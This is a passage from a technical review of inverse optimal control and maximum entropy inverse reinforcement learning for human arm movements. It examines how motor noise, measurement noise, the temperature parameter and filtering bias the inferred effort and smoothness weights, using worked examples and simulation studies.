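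A single set of changing weights for all people and postures also did better than the constant weights, but the size of the gain is doubtful. The 2026 paper reports an overall error of 11.2 degrees, a reduction of about 27%, but its results for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, a reduction of about 20%. The overall figures are identical to those for one posture in the person-by-person analysis, so they are probably a copying error.

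The new weights followed the same pattern for acceleration, with a smaller contribution from torque change in the middle of the reach. The 2026 paper argues that the energy cost in the original analysis may not be reliable, because the prediction errors in that analysis were so large that many mixtures could have fitted equally badly. If the inferred preference depends this much on the method, even with recordings of the same people, it is difficult to treat either mixture as a direct measurement of what people value.

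### Preference or caution

The acceleration weights could reflect either a real preference for smoothness or caution about signal-dependent noise, which the 2026 paper gives as a reason to avoid large accelerations. The paper also suggests that noise explains the torque-change weight and the large errors from one starting posture. But neither time-varying study measured the participants' noise or included it in the arm model, so the fitted model always predicts the same reach from a given starting position.

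The rise in the acceleration weight at the start and end of the reach could also have a simpler cause. Suppose a hand moves along a line, starting and ending at rest, and time t runs from 0 to 1. The actor has no noise and minimises jerk, with the same weight throughout. The observer, however, allows only a cost on squared acceleration, with a weight w(t) that can change. For any movement that is optimal under the observer's cost, w(t) multiplied by the acceleration must be a straight-line function of time. The acceleration of the actual reach is proportional to t(1 − t)(1 − 2t), so the observer can reproduce it exactly with

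w(t) ∝ 1/[t(1 − t)]

This weight is high at the start and end and lowest in the middle. After 5% of the movement time, it is about five times its value at the halfway point. A constant weight would make the hand start at full acceleration, but the actual reach builds up gradually, so the observer's model needs a higher weight at the ends to hold the acceleration down. The weight varies even though the actor's preferences stay the same and there is no noise to be cautious about.

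A minimum-variance reach also starts and stops gently, so it would probably produce a similar pattern. The published models have two joints and more candidate costs, including torque change, which may reduce the effect. Still, an observer could expect the acceleration weight to rise at both ends of almost any smooth reach, whatever makes it smooth.

The strongest evidence for noise avoidance comes from eye movements. *Saccadic Eye Movements Minimize the Consequences of Motor Noise* (van Beers, 2008) used an earlier estimate of motor noise to calculate which rapid eye movements would have the least variable endpoints. The noise had a signal-dependent part, which favours slow movements, and a constant part, which favours fast ones. For a 5-degree movement, the calculated optimal duration was 41.5 milliseconds, close to the duration people use. The calculation also explained why the eye takes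 longer to turn away from the straight-ahead position than to return, when its elasticity helps, and why vertical movements take longer than horizontal ones. The model included no separate preference for low effort or smoothness.

People have more control over the speed of their arms, and the speed they choose seems to depend on more than noise. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2016), in *The duration of reaching movement is longer than predicted by minimum variance*, asked people to reach without seeing their movements, at fast, medium and slow speeds and at the speed they preferred. Their endpoints varied least at the medium speed, but they preferred to move more slowly, which someone who only wanted to reduce the variance would not do. A dislike of effort could explain this preference, because slower reaches need less force.

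Studies of patients with Parkinson's disease also separate effort from noise. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a study by Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer in which patients were as accurate as healthy people at the same speed, and could move as fast when told to, but were much more reluctant to do so. Since their accuracy was normal, extra motor noise does not seem to explain their slowness, but an unusually high cost of effort might.

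Smoothness may also save energy. In *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021) had ten people swing both arms back and forth at five different rates. At faster rates, the swings were shorter, which kept the mechanical power roughly constant. But energy use, measured from their breath, rose from 5.3 to 19.0 watts above resting. The researchers attribute the increase to the energy needed to change muscle force quickly, because muscles use energy to pump calcium each time they switch on and off. When they added this energy to the energy used for mechanical work, their model predicted the familiar bell-shaped speed profile, even though it included no noise.

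This may answer Harris and Wolpert's objection that nobody had explained the advantage of smoothness. It also makes the mixture found in the reaches to a bar harder to interpret, because mechanical work is only part of the energy that muscles use. The separate weight on smoothness could partly represent a preference for saving energy. But Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not distinguish an energy cost from minimum variance, since both predict similar reaches. They think accuracy may dominate in fast, precise movements and energy in slower ones.

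In the bar data, mechanical energy is perhaps harder to explain as caution than smoothness is. If noise acted like a simple penalty on large commands, it might appear as a cost on torque or neural effort, but Berret and colleagues found that torque contributed only about 8% of the total and neural effort almost nothing. This is not decisive, because the best way to avoid noise depends on how much each command affects the distance to the bar, and none of the eight costs accounts for this. One test would be to simulate an arm that minimises only its endpoint variance, apply the same inverse method to its reaches, and see which costs the method infers.

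The existing recordings would also allow a rough test, comparing each person's scatter with their inferred weights. If the acceleration weight reflects caution, people with noisier muscles should tend to have higher weights. But scatter alone is an imperfect measure of muscle noise, especially here. People reached with their eyes closed, so some of the scatter came from errors in sensing the arm, and they could choose a different height each time. The finger experiments avoided the problem of varying choices by measuring each finger's noise in a task that left no choice about how to do it.

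## How maximum entropy models treat noise as choice

Maximum entropy models don't use the separate measurements of noise that the finger experiments needed. They assume that a person picks commands at random, with the probability of a command falling exponentially as its cost rises, and they attribute all the scatter in a recording to this random choice. The inferred weights then depend on how much a person's movements vary as well as on the average movement, so someone with noisier muscles can seem to care less about effort.

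*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the approach to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The cost of a route is a weighted sum of features such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. Drivers are inconsistent, so usually no set of weights makes every recorded route optimal. The researchers therefore required only that the model's routes match the recorded ones on average in these features. Many probability distributions over routes meet this requirement. They chose the one with the highest entropy, the most spread out, because it adds no preferences beyond those the averages require. In that distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(−cost). The observer then looks for the weights that make the recorded routes most probable.

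### A single random command

The simplified actor from earlier, at distance x from the target, has the cost q(x + u)² + ru². The maximum entropy model for its command is

p(u | x) ∝ exp(−[q(x + u)² + ru²])

Collecting the terms that contain u turns the bracket into

(q + r)(u + qx/(q + r))² + a part that does not depend on u

This is a normal distribution with mean −qx/(q + r) and variance 1/(2(q + r)). The mean is the optimal command, −Lx. The variance depends on the same two weights, and the formula has no term for the muscles. If the observer changes r to fit the scatter, the predicted average command changes too.

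Suppose the observer fixes q at 1, which is harmless in a noise-free model, and estimates r by maximum likelihood. The person's true gain is one half, so the correct answer is r = 1. The starting distances have a mean square of 1, and the muscles add scatter with a constant variance v. The observer cannot see the command and calculates it from the movement, so the scatter looks like part of the command. With plenty of data, the estimate of r solves

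(1/4 + v)(1 + r)² − (1 + r)/2 − 1 = 0

| Scatter variance v | Mean squared command | Inferred effort weight r | Gain predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

These three people have the same preferences and correct the same share of each deviation, but the noisiest appears to mind effort less than a third as much as the steadiest. The model measures effort by the mean squared command, and the best fit reproduces the observed value. Deliberate corrections contribute 0.25 to that value and the scatter adds its variance, v, so the observer counts the muscles' errors as effort the person was willing to make. At a variance of 1.25, the inferred effort weight reaches zero.

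Here noise lowers the inferred effort weight, whereas caution raised it in the earlier single-command example.

The result also depends on the units, which is a sign that something is wrong. If the distances in the middle row are in centimetres, converting them to millimetres while keeping q = 1 lowers the inferred effort weight from 1.00 to 0.42. In the noise-free model, the conversion would make no difference, because r/q has no units here.

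### Freeing the scale

The usual remedy is to divide the cost by an additional parameter λ, called the temperature:

p(u | x) ∝ exp(−[q(x + u)² + ru²]/λ)

The mean stays the same, but the variance becomes λ/(2(q + r)). The observer can now fit the average correction with r and the scatter with λ. In all three rows of the table, the estimate of r becomes 1 and the estimate of λ is 4v, which gives 0.2, 1 and 2 respectively. This fully solves the problem for a single command with constant noise.

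Leaving the temperature at 1 and estimating both q and r is equivalent, because multiplying the cost and the temperature by the same number leaves the behaviour unchanged (*Blind Inverse Game Theory*, 2025). *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) fixes the temperature this way "without loss of generality". *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that a wrong temperature does no serious harm in models of this kind. But this holds only if the estimated cost can rescale to compensate, which it cannot do when an observer fixes both the temperature and one of the weights, as in the table.

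Noise can also distort comparisons between people. With the temperature at 1 and both weights free, the steadiest person in the table gets q = r = 5 and the noisiest gets q = r = 0.5. The noisiest person seems to care a tenth as much about everything, although the ratio of q to r is correct for both. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard method that gives several people one shared cost and sets each person's temperature in advance, so errors in the temperatures could distort the shared cost. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) treats the cost and the temperature as separate parameters when it sorts recordings into groups. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that assuming a known temperature is a common convention, and that differences in randomness, skill or measurement noise all act like different temperatures.

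### Noise that one temperature cannot describe

With several commands, the model's scatter has a shape as well as a size. For linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the covariance of the command is

(λ/2)(R + BᵀSB)⁻¹

where S is the cost-to-go matrix from before. *Variational Dynamic Programming for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) derives this result without the factor of one half, because its cost already contains one. *Maximum entropy optimal density control of discrete-time linear systems and Schrödinger bridges* (2022) shows that the average command is still the ordinary optimal one. The temperature scales the whole covariance, but the cost determines how the scatter in one direction compares with the scatter in another.

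Muscles do not follow this rule. For example, a person might move a hand in two directions with the same preferences and a gain of one half in both, but with a scatter variance of 0.05 sideways and 0.5 forwards. The observer sets the error weight to 1 in both directions and estimates the two effort weights and a shared temperature. The best fit gives effort weights of 1.85 sideways and 0.54 forwards, although the true value is 1 for both. These errors are almost the same as those in the table, even though the scale is now free. If the observer also lets the error weights differ, the fit recovers the correct ratio of effort weight to error weight in each direction, but the person appears to care ten times as much about both effort and error when moving sideways.

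The force-sharing experiment, in which students relied more on the steadier index finger, shows how treating noise as choice could mislead. In a maximum entropy model, the index finger's heavier use is evidence of a lower effort weight, but its smaller scatter is evidence of a higher one, so the fit would have to compromise. The link between scatter and effort weight is more direct in continuous time, where *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations for Maximum Entropy Optimal Control* (2020) finds a covariance proportional to R⁻¹. An observer would therefore infer a lower effort weight in noisier directions.

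The model also predicts that scatter depends on when a command occurs. In the earlier three-step movement, with r = 0.01 and no muscle noise in the model, the predicted standard deviation of the first two commands is seven to eight times that of the last. The model allows more randomness early because later commands can correct it. With r = 1, the ratio is about 1.2. If a person's muscles add the same scatter to every command, a higher effort weight will match this even scatter better, so the estimate rises. Constant noise can therefore raise or lower the estimated effort weight, depending on the task and on what the observer holds fixed.

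The model also misrepresents noise that grows with the command. Its covariance formula contains neither x nor u, so it predicts as much scatter for a tiny correction as for a large one. Fitting the temperature can match the average scatter but doesn't account for the actor's caution, so the cautious actor from the earlier example still gets an effort weight of 0.10 instead of 0.01.

### Why noisy demonstrations flatten the cost

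To calculate the likelihood, the observer has to compare the recorded movement with every other movement the person could have made. This is rarely feasible for long movements with continuous commands. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid the comparison with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the cost with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature at the recorded movement. Let g be the gradient of the total cost with respect to the commands, H the matrix of second derivatives, and d the number of commands. The log-likelihood is then approximately

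−½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π

(Levine and Koltun write it in terms of reward, the negative of cost, so their signs differ.) The gradient is zero at a local minimum of the cost, so the first term, like the optimality residual, penalises weights for which the recording is far from optimal. The second term favours costs that rise steeply around the recording. It also excludes the trivial answer of setting every weight to zero, which would make the gradient zero but the log-determinant minus infinity.

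A noisy movement almost never lies exactly at a minimum, so its gradient is not zero even under the true cost. If the observer multiplies the whole cost by a factor c, the terms that depend on c are

−(c/2) gᵀH⁻¹g + (d/2) log c

and the best factor is c = d/(gᵀH⁻¹g). When the noise doubles all the deviations from the optimal movement, the gradient doubles too, at least for a quadratic cost, and the best factor falls to a quarter. The noisier the demonstration, the flatter the inferred cost.

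If every weight shrank by the same factor, this would only be a change of temperature. But the likelihood also depends on the direction of the deviations, and the fit can improve by flattening the cost more in some directions than in others. The single-command example is an extreme case. Because q was fixed, only r could reduce the curvature, so r absorbed all of the noise. (The Laplace approximation is exact there, since the cost is quadratic.)

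Levine and Koltun tested the method on simulated navigation and robot arms, and recovered costs that produced nearly the right behaviour. The simulated demonstrations were at least locally optimal, so these tests do not show how noise affects the weights. They also learned costs from recordings of people driving in a simulator in three styles. For aggressive driving, the learned cost produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, compared with the person's 158.2 km/h. For tailgating, the speeds were 97.5 and 115.3 km/h. The drivers' true costs are unknown, so these results test the behaviour but not the weights.

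The method assumes deterministic dynamics, and so does *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019), which replaces the Laplace approximation with random sampling. Both therefore treat any disturbance to the movement as part of the actor's choice.

### Lucky disturbances and the causal version

The model must be modified when the same command can lead to different outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiply exp(−cost) by the probability of each random outcome along the path. They present this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Their model is called trajectory-level because it scores the whole path at once, including the parts the actor did not control.

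A single reach shows what goes wrong. Let the hand start 3 cm from the target, with q = r = 1, and let the muscles add an error with a constant variance of 0.5 cm². Noise of constant size does not change the best plan, which is to move 1.5 cm. The trajectory-level model instead gives a command and a final position x′ the joint probability

p(u, x′ | x) ∝ exp(−[(x′ − x − u)² + x′² + u²])

where the first square comes from the noise. Its average command moves the hand only 1 cm. A disturbance then carries the hand another centimetre towards the target, on average, and it ends up 1 cm away. Real disturbances have no such tendency, but paths with helpful ones cost less, so the model makes them more probable.

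Averaging over the final position reduces the error weight from q to q/(1 + 2qσ²), where σ² is the noise variance. Here it falls from 1 to 0.5, so the observer also has to lower the inferred effort weight to 0.5 to reproduce the person's real gain of one half.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a more extreme example. An actor can take a safe two-step path to a goal or a shortcut that succeeds half the time and otherwise brings a loss 100 times as large as the reward. The trajectory-level model treats the shortcut's success as something the actor can choose for an added penalty of log 2, about 0.7. If the actor discounts later rewards enough, the model predicts that the actor will take the shortcut, although its expected reward is far lower.

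The causal version of the model removes this optimism. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, take the dynamics as given and maximise only the entropy of the actions, each conditioned on what the actor has seen so far. If V is the value of the next state, the two models evaluate an action by

- Trajectory-level: log E[exp(V)]
- Causal: E[V]

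where E averages over the random outcomes. In the first expression, as Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out, one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones. The second is the ordinary expected value. With deterministic dynamics the two are the same. In a simulated chase between three agents whose moves sometimes failed, the causal model consistently predicted their actions better. Even so, the trajectory-level formula for random dynamics remains in use, for example in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

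For the reach above, the causal model predicts the right average command of 1.5 cm. If the observer includes signal-dependent noise in the dynamics, the model can also account for caution, because the expected cost then contains the term qk²u². But this requires a model of the noise, which maximum entropy methods were supposed to make unnecessary. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* finds that even a small error in the assumed dynamics can badly distort the inferred reward.

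The causal model also requires knowing which command the actor issued. In a simulator or a robot, the observer can record the command and the resulting movement separately. If the observer reconstructs a person's command from the movement using a noise-free model of the arm, the estimate of u again includes the muscles' errors, and the causal model treats them as choices.

### When imperfect demonstrations are good enough

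The main argument for these models is that strict optimality is a worse assumption. Every real recording contains mistakes, and a model of a perfect actor gives most of them zero probability. Gleave and Toyer note that a model with random choice gives any set of demonstrations a positive probability. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the strict optimality model is not robust to any error in its assumptions about behaviour, and that the causal entropy model is more robust.

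Ziebart and colleagues showed the practical benefit in a helicopter simulation. They generated five flights by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller, then compared the costs learned by the causal entropy model and by an earlier method. The earlier method did poorly because no cost makes such flights optimal. A controller optimized for the causal entropy model's cost did at least as well as the noisy demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. This is because the fitted model matches the average squares and products of the states and of the actions, which guarantees that it performs as well on average as the demonstrator under any quadratic cost built from those averages, including the unknown true one.

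This guarantee is useful for getting a machine to copy a skill, but it applies to performance and does not ensure that the individual weights are correct. The simulation also favoured the model because the noise really was in the choice of action. The taxi data were similar, because taking a turn is a choice and the road network makes its result almost certain. In hand movements, however, much of the scatter arises after the choice.

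Estimating the temperature helps when mistakes are random. In simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), it improved the inferred rewards, especially for people who acted more noisily. Setting the temperature too low made the observer treat mistakes as preferences. But *Human irrationality* (2021) shows that random choice is a poor default when people deviate systematically, for example by looking only a few steps ahead. Assuming random choice in such cases harmed the inference much more than the deviations themselves did. Caution about motor noise is also systematic, so the same assumption may harm inference there too.

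The size of the errors is hard to predict in general. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, note that no theory yet explains how the approximations in maximum entropy methods affect their accuracy. The approach seems safest for predicting or copying behaviour, or for estimating a single ratio of weights when the noise is constant and the scale is free. It is riskier for comparing the preferences of people whose movements differ in precision, such as patients and healthy volunteers.

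An observer can also combine random choice with a physical model of noise, as Straub and colleagues do. Random choice then only has to account for the variability that sensory and motor noise do not explain.

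## How measurement noise biases effort and smoothness weights

Measurement noise distorts the inferred weights even though it does not affect the movement, because the observer treats the recorded positions as the ones the actor responded to. The effort weight can be too high or too low, depending on how the observer obtains the commands and which weight they hold fixed. The smoothness weight tends to be too low with raw recordings and too high with heavily processed ones. The scalar examples are again invented for illustration.

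### Estimating the gain from noisy positions

Take an actor who keeps a hand on a target indefinitely and pays qx² + ru² at every step, instead of looking only one step ahead. The hand moves according to

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

where wₜ is execution noise of constant size. Because the task never ends, the cost-to-go S is the same at every step. It satisfies S = q + S(1 − L), so S = q/L. Inserting this into L = S/(r + S) gives

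r/q = (1 − L)/L²

With equal weights, L is 0.618, so the actor removes about 62% of each deviation.

An observer who knows the true positions can estimate L by fitting u = −Lx to the commands with least squares. Execution noise does not bias this estimate, even if the observer calculates each command from the movement, as xₜ₊₁ − xₜ, and so includes the muscles' error wₜ. That error arises after the position xₜ and is unrelated to it, so it averages out with enough data. Execution noise also helps the estimate, because it keeps pushing the hand off the target and gives the actor something to correct.

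Now suppose that the observer records the commands accurately, as when a joystick moves a cursor, but records the positions with independent errors. Real variation in position makes up 80% of the recorded variance, and the actor responds only to that variation. The same commands are spread over a wider range of recorded positions, so the fitted line is flatter. The apparent gain is 0.8 × 0.618 = 0.494, and the inferred ratio r/q rises from 1.0 to 2.07, so the actor seems to mind effort about twice as much as they really do.

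Statisticians call this attenuation. It is the classic result for an errors-in-variables problem, a regression whose explanatory variables themselves contain errors. More data does not help. A consistent estimator converges to the true value as data accumulate, but this one converges to 0.494. (Errors in the actor's own perception have a different effect, because the actor acts on them.)

Observers of human movement usually have to calculate the commands from the same noisy positions. If the camera places the hand 1 mm too far to the right at one step, the hand then seems to move 1 mm to the left. This is the same false correction as in the earlier example of a camera error. The apparent gain is an average of the actor's real gain and the gain of these false corrections, which is 1:

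0.8 × 0.618 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.694

The inferred ratio falls to 0.63, so the actor seems to put too little weight on effort. The positions and camera are the same as before, and only the source of the commands has changed.

| Real share of recorded variance | Inferred r/q, commands recorded accurately | Inferred r/q, commands calculated from positions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 2.07 | 0.63 |
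| 50% | 7.24 | 0.29 |

The last two rows could describe two people with the same preferences, recorded by the same camera. If one person has half as much motor noise as the other, that person's hand strays half as far from the target, and real movement accounts for 50% of the recorded variance instead of 80%. The steadier person's weights are therefore more distorted, which can make comparisons between people misleading even with identical equipment.

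A realistic arm model has several state variables, and the observer usually calculates velocity from the noisy positions. Several explanatory variables then contain errors that are correlated with each other, so there is no simple rule for which gains come out too high and which too low.

### Bias in the optimality residual

Residual methods skip the gain and estimate the weights directly, as Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl did in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*. For the actor who looks one step ahead, the residual is again

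q(x + u) + ru

The observer fixes the scale, then picks the weights with the smallest sum of squared residuals over all recorded pairs of x and u.

Let the true weights be equal, so that the actor halves each deviation. If the observer fixes q at 1, the best estimate is

1 + r = −(average of xu)/(average of u²)

Without noise this is 2, so r is 1, as it should be. If only 80% of the variance in the recorded commands is real, the average of u² is a quarter too large, 1 + r falls to 1.6, and r comes out as 0.6. Repeating the calculation for other cases gives the following estimates of r/q, whose true value is 1:

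| Noisy variable (80% of variance real) | q fixed at 1 | r fixed at 1 | q + r fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position x | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Command u | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

The pattern depends on which weights multiply the noise in the residual. Noise in x is multiplied by the error weight, q. If q is free, the fit shrinks it to reduce the total residual, which makes error look less important and effort more important. If q is fixed, noise in x causes no bias, because changing the effort weight, r, doesn't affect its contribution. Noise in u is multiplied by q + r, so the fit shrinks whichever weight is free, unless the observer has fixed the sum.

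Noise in the data makes the ratio of the inferred weights depend on the choice of scale, which would otherwise only affect how the result is presented. Two researchers could analyse the same recording, one with q fixed and the other with r fixed, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the person cares more about effort or error.

Execution noise was harmless in the regression, but it isn't here. Commands reconstructed from the movement include the muscles' errors, which affect the residual just as measurement noise in u does.

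*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) proves by counterexample that residual methods are not consistent in general. In the counterexample, an actor chooses a position x between 0 and 10 to minimise x² − (θ + c)x, and an observer who knows c tries to infer θ. The best position is (θ + c)/2, capped at 10. The true θ is 10, c is either 0 or 20 with equal probability, and each recorded position is 1 too high or 1 too low.

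When c is 0, the best position is 5. Recordings of 4 and 6 correspond to θ = 8 and θ = 12, which average to the true value of 10. When c is 20, the actor would go to 15 but has to stop at the limit of 10. A recording of 9 then looks as if the actor stopped short of the limit while the cost was still falling steeply. A smaller θ makes the cost less steep at that point, so the fit lowers θ. A recording of 11 has a similar effect. With unlimited data, the residual method converges to 6.59 instead of 10. A related method, which expresses optimality as a variational inequality, converges to 9.84.

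According to Aswani and colleagues, the general problem is that these methods minimise the wrong error. They measure how suboptimal the recorded movement is, but noise shifts the recorded position, and the same shift can produce very different amounts of suboptimality. If the observer instead chooses the θ that best predicts the recorded positions, the estimate converges to the true value. Trials at the limit then have no influence, because every θ predicts 10 there. Estimators that treat the recorded movement as uncertain build on this idea.

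The counterexample depends on the limit at 10. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) raises the same difficulty for human demonstrations, which may not touch the same limits as the optimal movement. This may matter less for ordinary reaching, because people rarely move near their physical limits. Bečanović and colleagues leave such limits out of their model for this reason. But the table above shows that bias can arise without any limits, when an unknown weight multiplies a noisy quantity.

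Aswani and colleagues also measured the effect of more data. In one simulation, in which the assumed model was also wrong, increasing the number of observations from 10 to 1,000 raised the residual method's prediction error, excluding unavoidable noise, from 0.36 to 0.52, and lowered that of their own method from 0.42 to 0.07. When they predicted real thermostat settings in a university building from the outside temperature, the mean squared error was 2.22 for the residual method and 1.31 for theirs. The thermostat data are a weaker test of measurement noise, since much of their variation presumably came from people's choices.

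Colombel's doctoral thesis, *Analyse du mouvement humain pour l'assistance à la personne* (2022), uses a simplified two-joint reach to show how the residual method projects a noisy recording onto the set of optimal movements. A bilevel method moves the recording to the nearest optimal movement, but the residual method moves it along a line on which the inferred weights are constant. These lines do not generally lead to the nearest optimal movement, and the result depends strongly on the noise.

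### What differentiation does to smoothness

Cameras record position, but smoothness costs need acceleration or jerk. To calculate jerk, an observer can take differences of the recorded positions three times:

(xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)/Δt³

If the errors in the four positions are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(1 + 9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.47, times that of a single error. The result is then divided by the cube of a very short time. At 100 samples a second, an error of 1 mm becomes a jerk error of about 4,470 m/s³. The table compares such errors with a minimum-jerk reach of 0.3 m that lasts half a second:

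| Quantity | Peak in the true reach | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3 m | 0.001 m |
| Velocity | 1.1 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| Acceleration | 6.9 m/s² | 24 m/s² |
| Jerk | 144 m/s³ | 4,470 m/s³ |

A smoothness cost adds up squared jerk, and its recorded value is nearly 5,000 times the true one. A camera ten times as precise would still leave an error in jerk three times as large as the peak jerk. Doubling the camera's sampling rate would multiply the error by eight. However, real errors are not always independent. When a marker slides slowly with the skin, successive position errors are similar and largely cancel in the differences used to compute jerk.

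An observer who treats the raw data as the true movement will conclude that the person doesn't mind jerky movement. Suppose a person follows a target that moves back and forth 5 cm either side of a centre, twice a second. Even if they copied the target exactly, their peak jerk would be only about 99 m/s³. If the observer tries to choose a smoothness weight that makes the model's mean squared jerk match the raw recording's, no positive weight produces enough jerk, so the best estimate is zero. Maximum entropy models are vulnerable to the same problem because they match average costs.

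Residual methods also tend to underestimate the smoothness weight if it is free. The gradient of a squared-jerk cost with respect to position involves sixth differences, so it contains far more noise than the gradients of most other costs. Least squares can reduce the total residual by shrinking the weight that multiplies this noise, just as it shrank q when the position was noisy. If the observer fixes the smoothness weight, the noise biases the other weights instead.

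### How filtering, curve fitting and averaging add smoothness

Researchers usually filter their recordings to remove noise before they infer costs. Filtering can also remove some of the person's actual movement, which makes the person seem to care more about smoothness than they do.

The moving target shows the size of this effect. Let the person know the target's motion in advance and minimise squared error plus s times squared jerk. If the target follows a sine wave with angular frequency ω, the best response is a sine wave whose amplitude is smaller by the factor

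G = 1/(1 + sω⁶)

For example, a person who covers 90% of the target's range has sω⁶ = 0.111. If the target oscillates twice a second and the observer smooths the recording by averaging positions over 0.1-second windows, the measured amplitude falls by about 6%. The person then seems to cover only 84% of the range, and the inferred smoothness weight is about 70% too high.

A gentler filter distorts the weight less. A common type, a second-order Butterworth filter with a cut-off of 10 cycles a second, would make the weight in this example only about 1% too high. But gentler filters also leave more noise. In the half-second reach above, even an ideal filter that removed everything above 10 cycles a second would leave a jerk error of about 42 m/s³, enough to raise the mean squared jerk by roughly 40%. Lowering the cut-off to 6 cycles a second would reduce the error to about 7 m/s³, but would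 also remove more of the movement. The same recording can therefore give a smoothness weight that is too low or too high, depending on the filter. Applying the same filter to the model's predictions before comparing them with the data would remove much of the filter's distortion.

Curve fitting can introduce a preference for smoothness more directly. A smoothing spline is the curve that minimises the squared distance to the data plus λ times a measure of roughness, which can be squared jerk. This is the same cost as the person's, with the recording in place of the target. The two reductions in amplitude multiply, so an observer who treats the fitted curve as the person's movement infers a smoothness weight of

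s + λ + sλω⁶

The observer's smoothing adds its parameter, λ, and a further term to the person's preference for smoothness. A person with no such preference would appear to have a weight of λ.

Polynomials have a similar effect if they have too few free coefficients. Fixing the position, velocity and acceleration at both ends of a reach completely determines a fifth-degree polynomial. If the reach starts and ends at rest, the fitted curve is the minimum-jerk movement, whatever the person did in between. In Colombel's simplified reach, a sixth-degree polynomial leaves one free coefficient per joint. This makes the calculations quick and suppresses noise, but the polynomial can represent few movements that are not smooth.

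Averaging repeated movements reduces independent errors without smoothing any single movement, but the error falls slowly as movements are added. Averaging 20 reaches lowers the jerk error from 4,470 to 1,000 m/s³, which is still seven times the peak jerk of the true reach. Averaging also blurs the movements if their timing varies. In the moving-target example, timing differences with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds would lower the average amplitude by about 3% and raise the inferred smoothness weight by about a third.

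Filtering and averaging may also have added to the smoothness cost inferred from the reaches to a bar. The filter, at about 10 Hz, probably contributed little. Averaging could have contributed more if the reaches still differed in timing after the researchers aligned them, but the amount is hard to estimate without the individual recordings.

### Noise tests on simulated arms and walking

Colombel tested a residual method on ten simulated reaches of a two-joint arm. Each reach was optimal for a known mixture of up to eight costs, which were the squared torque, jerk, acceleration and mechanical power at each joint. Colombel added random errors at eight levels, ten times each, and compared the inferred weights with the true ones. Colombel also checked whether minimising the inferred cost would reproduce the original reach.

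The results depended on where the errors entered. In one condition, the angles, velocities and accelerations each received separate errors of the same numerical size. For seven of the ten reaches, the reconstructed movements became absurd when the standard deviation reached 0.1 (in radians, radians per second and radians per second squared). This happened at about 0.03 for two of the others and at about 0.3 for the last.

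In a more realistic condition, Colombel added errors only to the angles and calculated the velocities and accelerations from them. Most reaches failed with very small errors. Even four of the five most robust reaches gave absurd reconstructions when the errors reached 0.003 radians, or about 0.2 degrees. Differentiation explains the contrast because it amplifies errors. At 100 samples a second, independent errors of 0.003 radians in the angle become errors of more than 70 radians per second squared in the acceleration.

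With separate errors, the recorded velocity was also no longer the rate of change of the recorded angle, but this mechanical inconsistency did much less harm than differentiated noise. Colombel concludes that accurate values of the quantities in the cost matter more than consistency, and recommends filtering the recording or describing it with a few parameters. Colombel also rules out using this method with the Kinect, an inexpensive depth camera, because its recordings are too noisy.

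Colombel, Daney and Charpillet published the same simulations in *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (2022). Bečanović and colleagues cite them as evidence of large errors in both weights and movements with 0.1 degrees of noise, and conclude that nobody should use the residual method in its current form on human data. They add that studies using the method have rarely solved the control problem again with the inferred weights to check whether those weights reproduce the person's movement.

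Such a check would expose the absurd reconstructions, but it can miss smaller errors in the weights. Colombel found that errors in the weights were not closely related to errors in the movement. Bečanović and colleagues saw the same in their simulations, where a method that matches whole trajectories sometimes recovered the movement well but the weights badly. They attribute this to costs with similar effects, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. When two costs are almost interchangeable, a small amount of noise can determine which gets the weight.

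Colombel's method includes a warning test that checks whether any set of weights could satisfy the optimality conditions. For half of the reaches, the recording still passed this test at the first noise level where the reconstruction failed.

Results for walking look more encouraging. In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2021) simulated a walker with two thighs, two shins and a torso. The walker minimised a weighted sum of squared hip torque, squared knee torque and squared torque change. They recorded a single step and added random errors to every signal, with a standard deviation of 5% of the signal's range. Their method generates many similar steps, adjusts each one until it obeys the laws of mechanics and the task's requirements, and looks for weights that give the recorded step a lower weighted sum than all the others.

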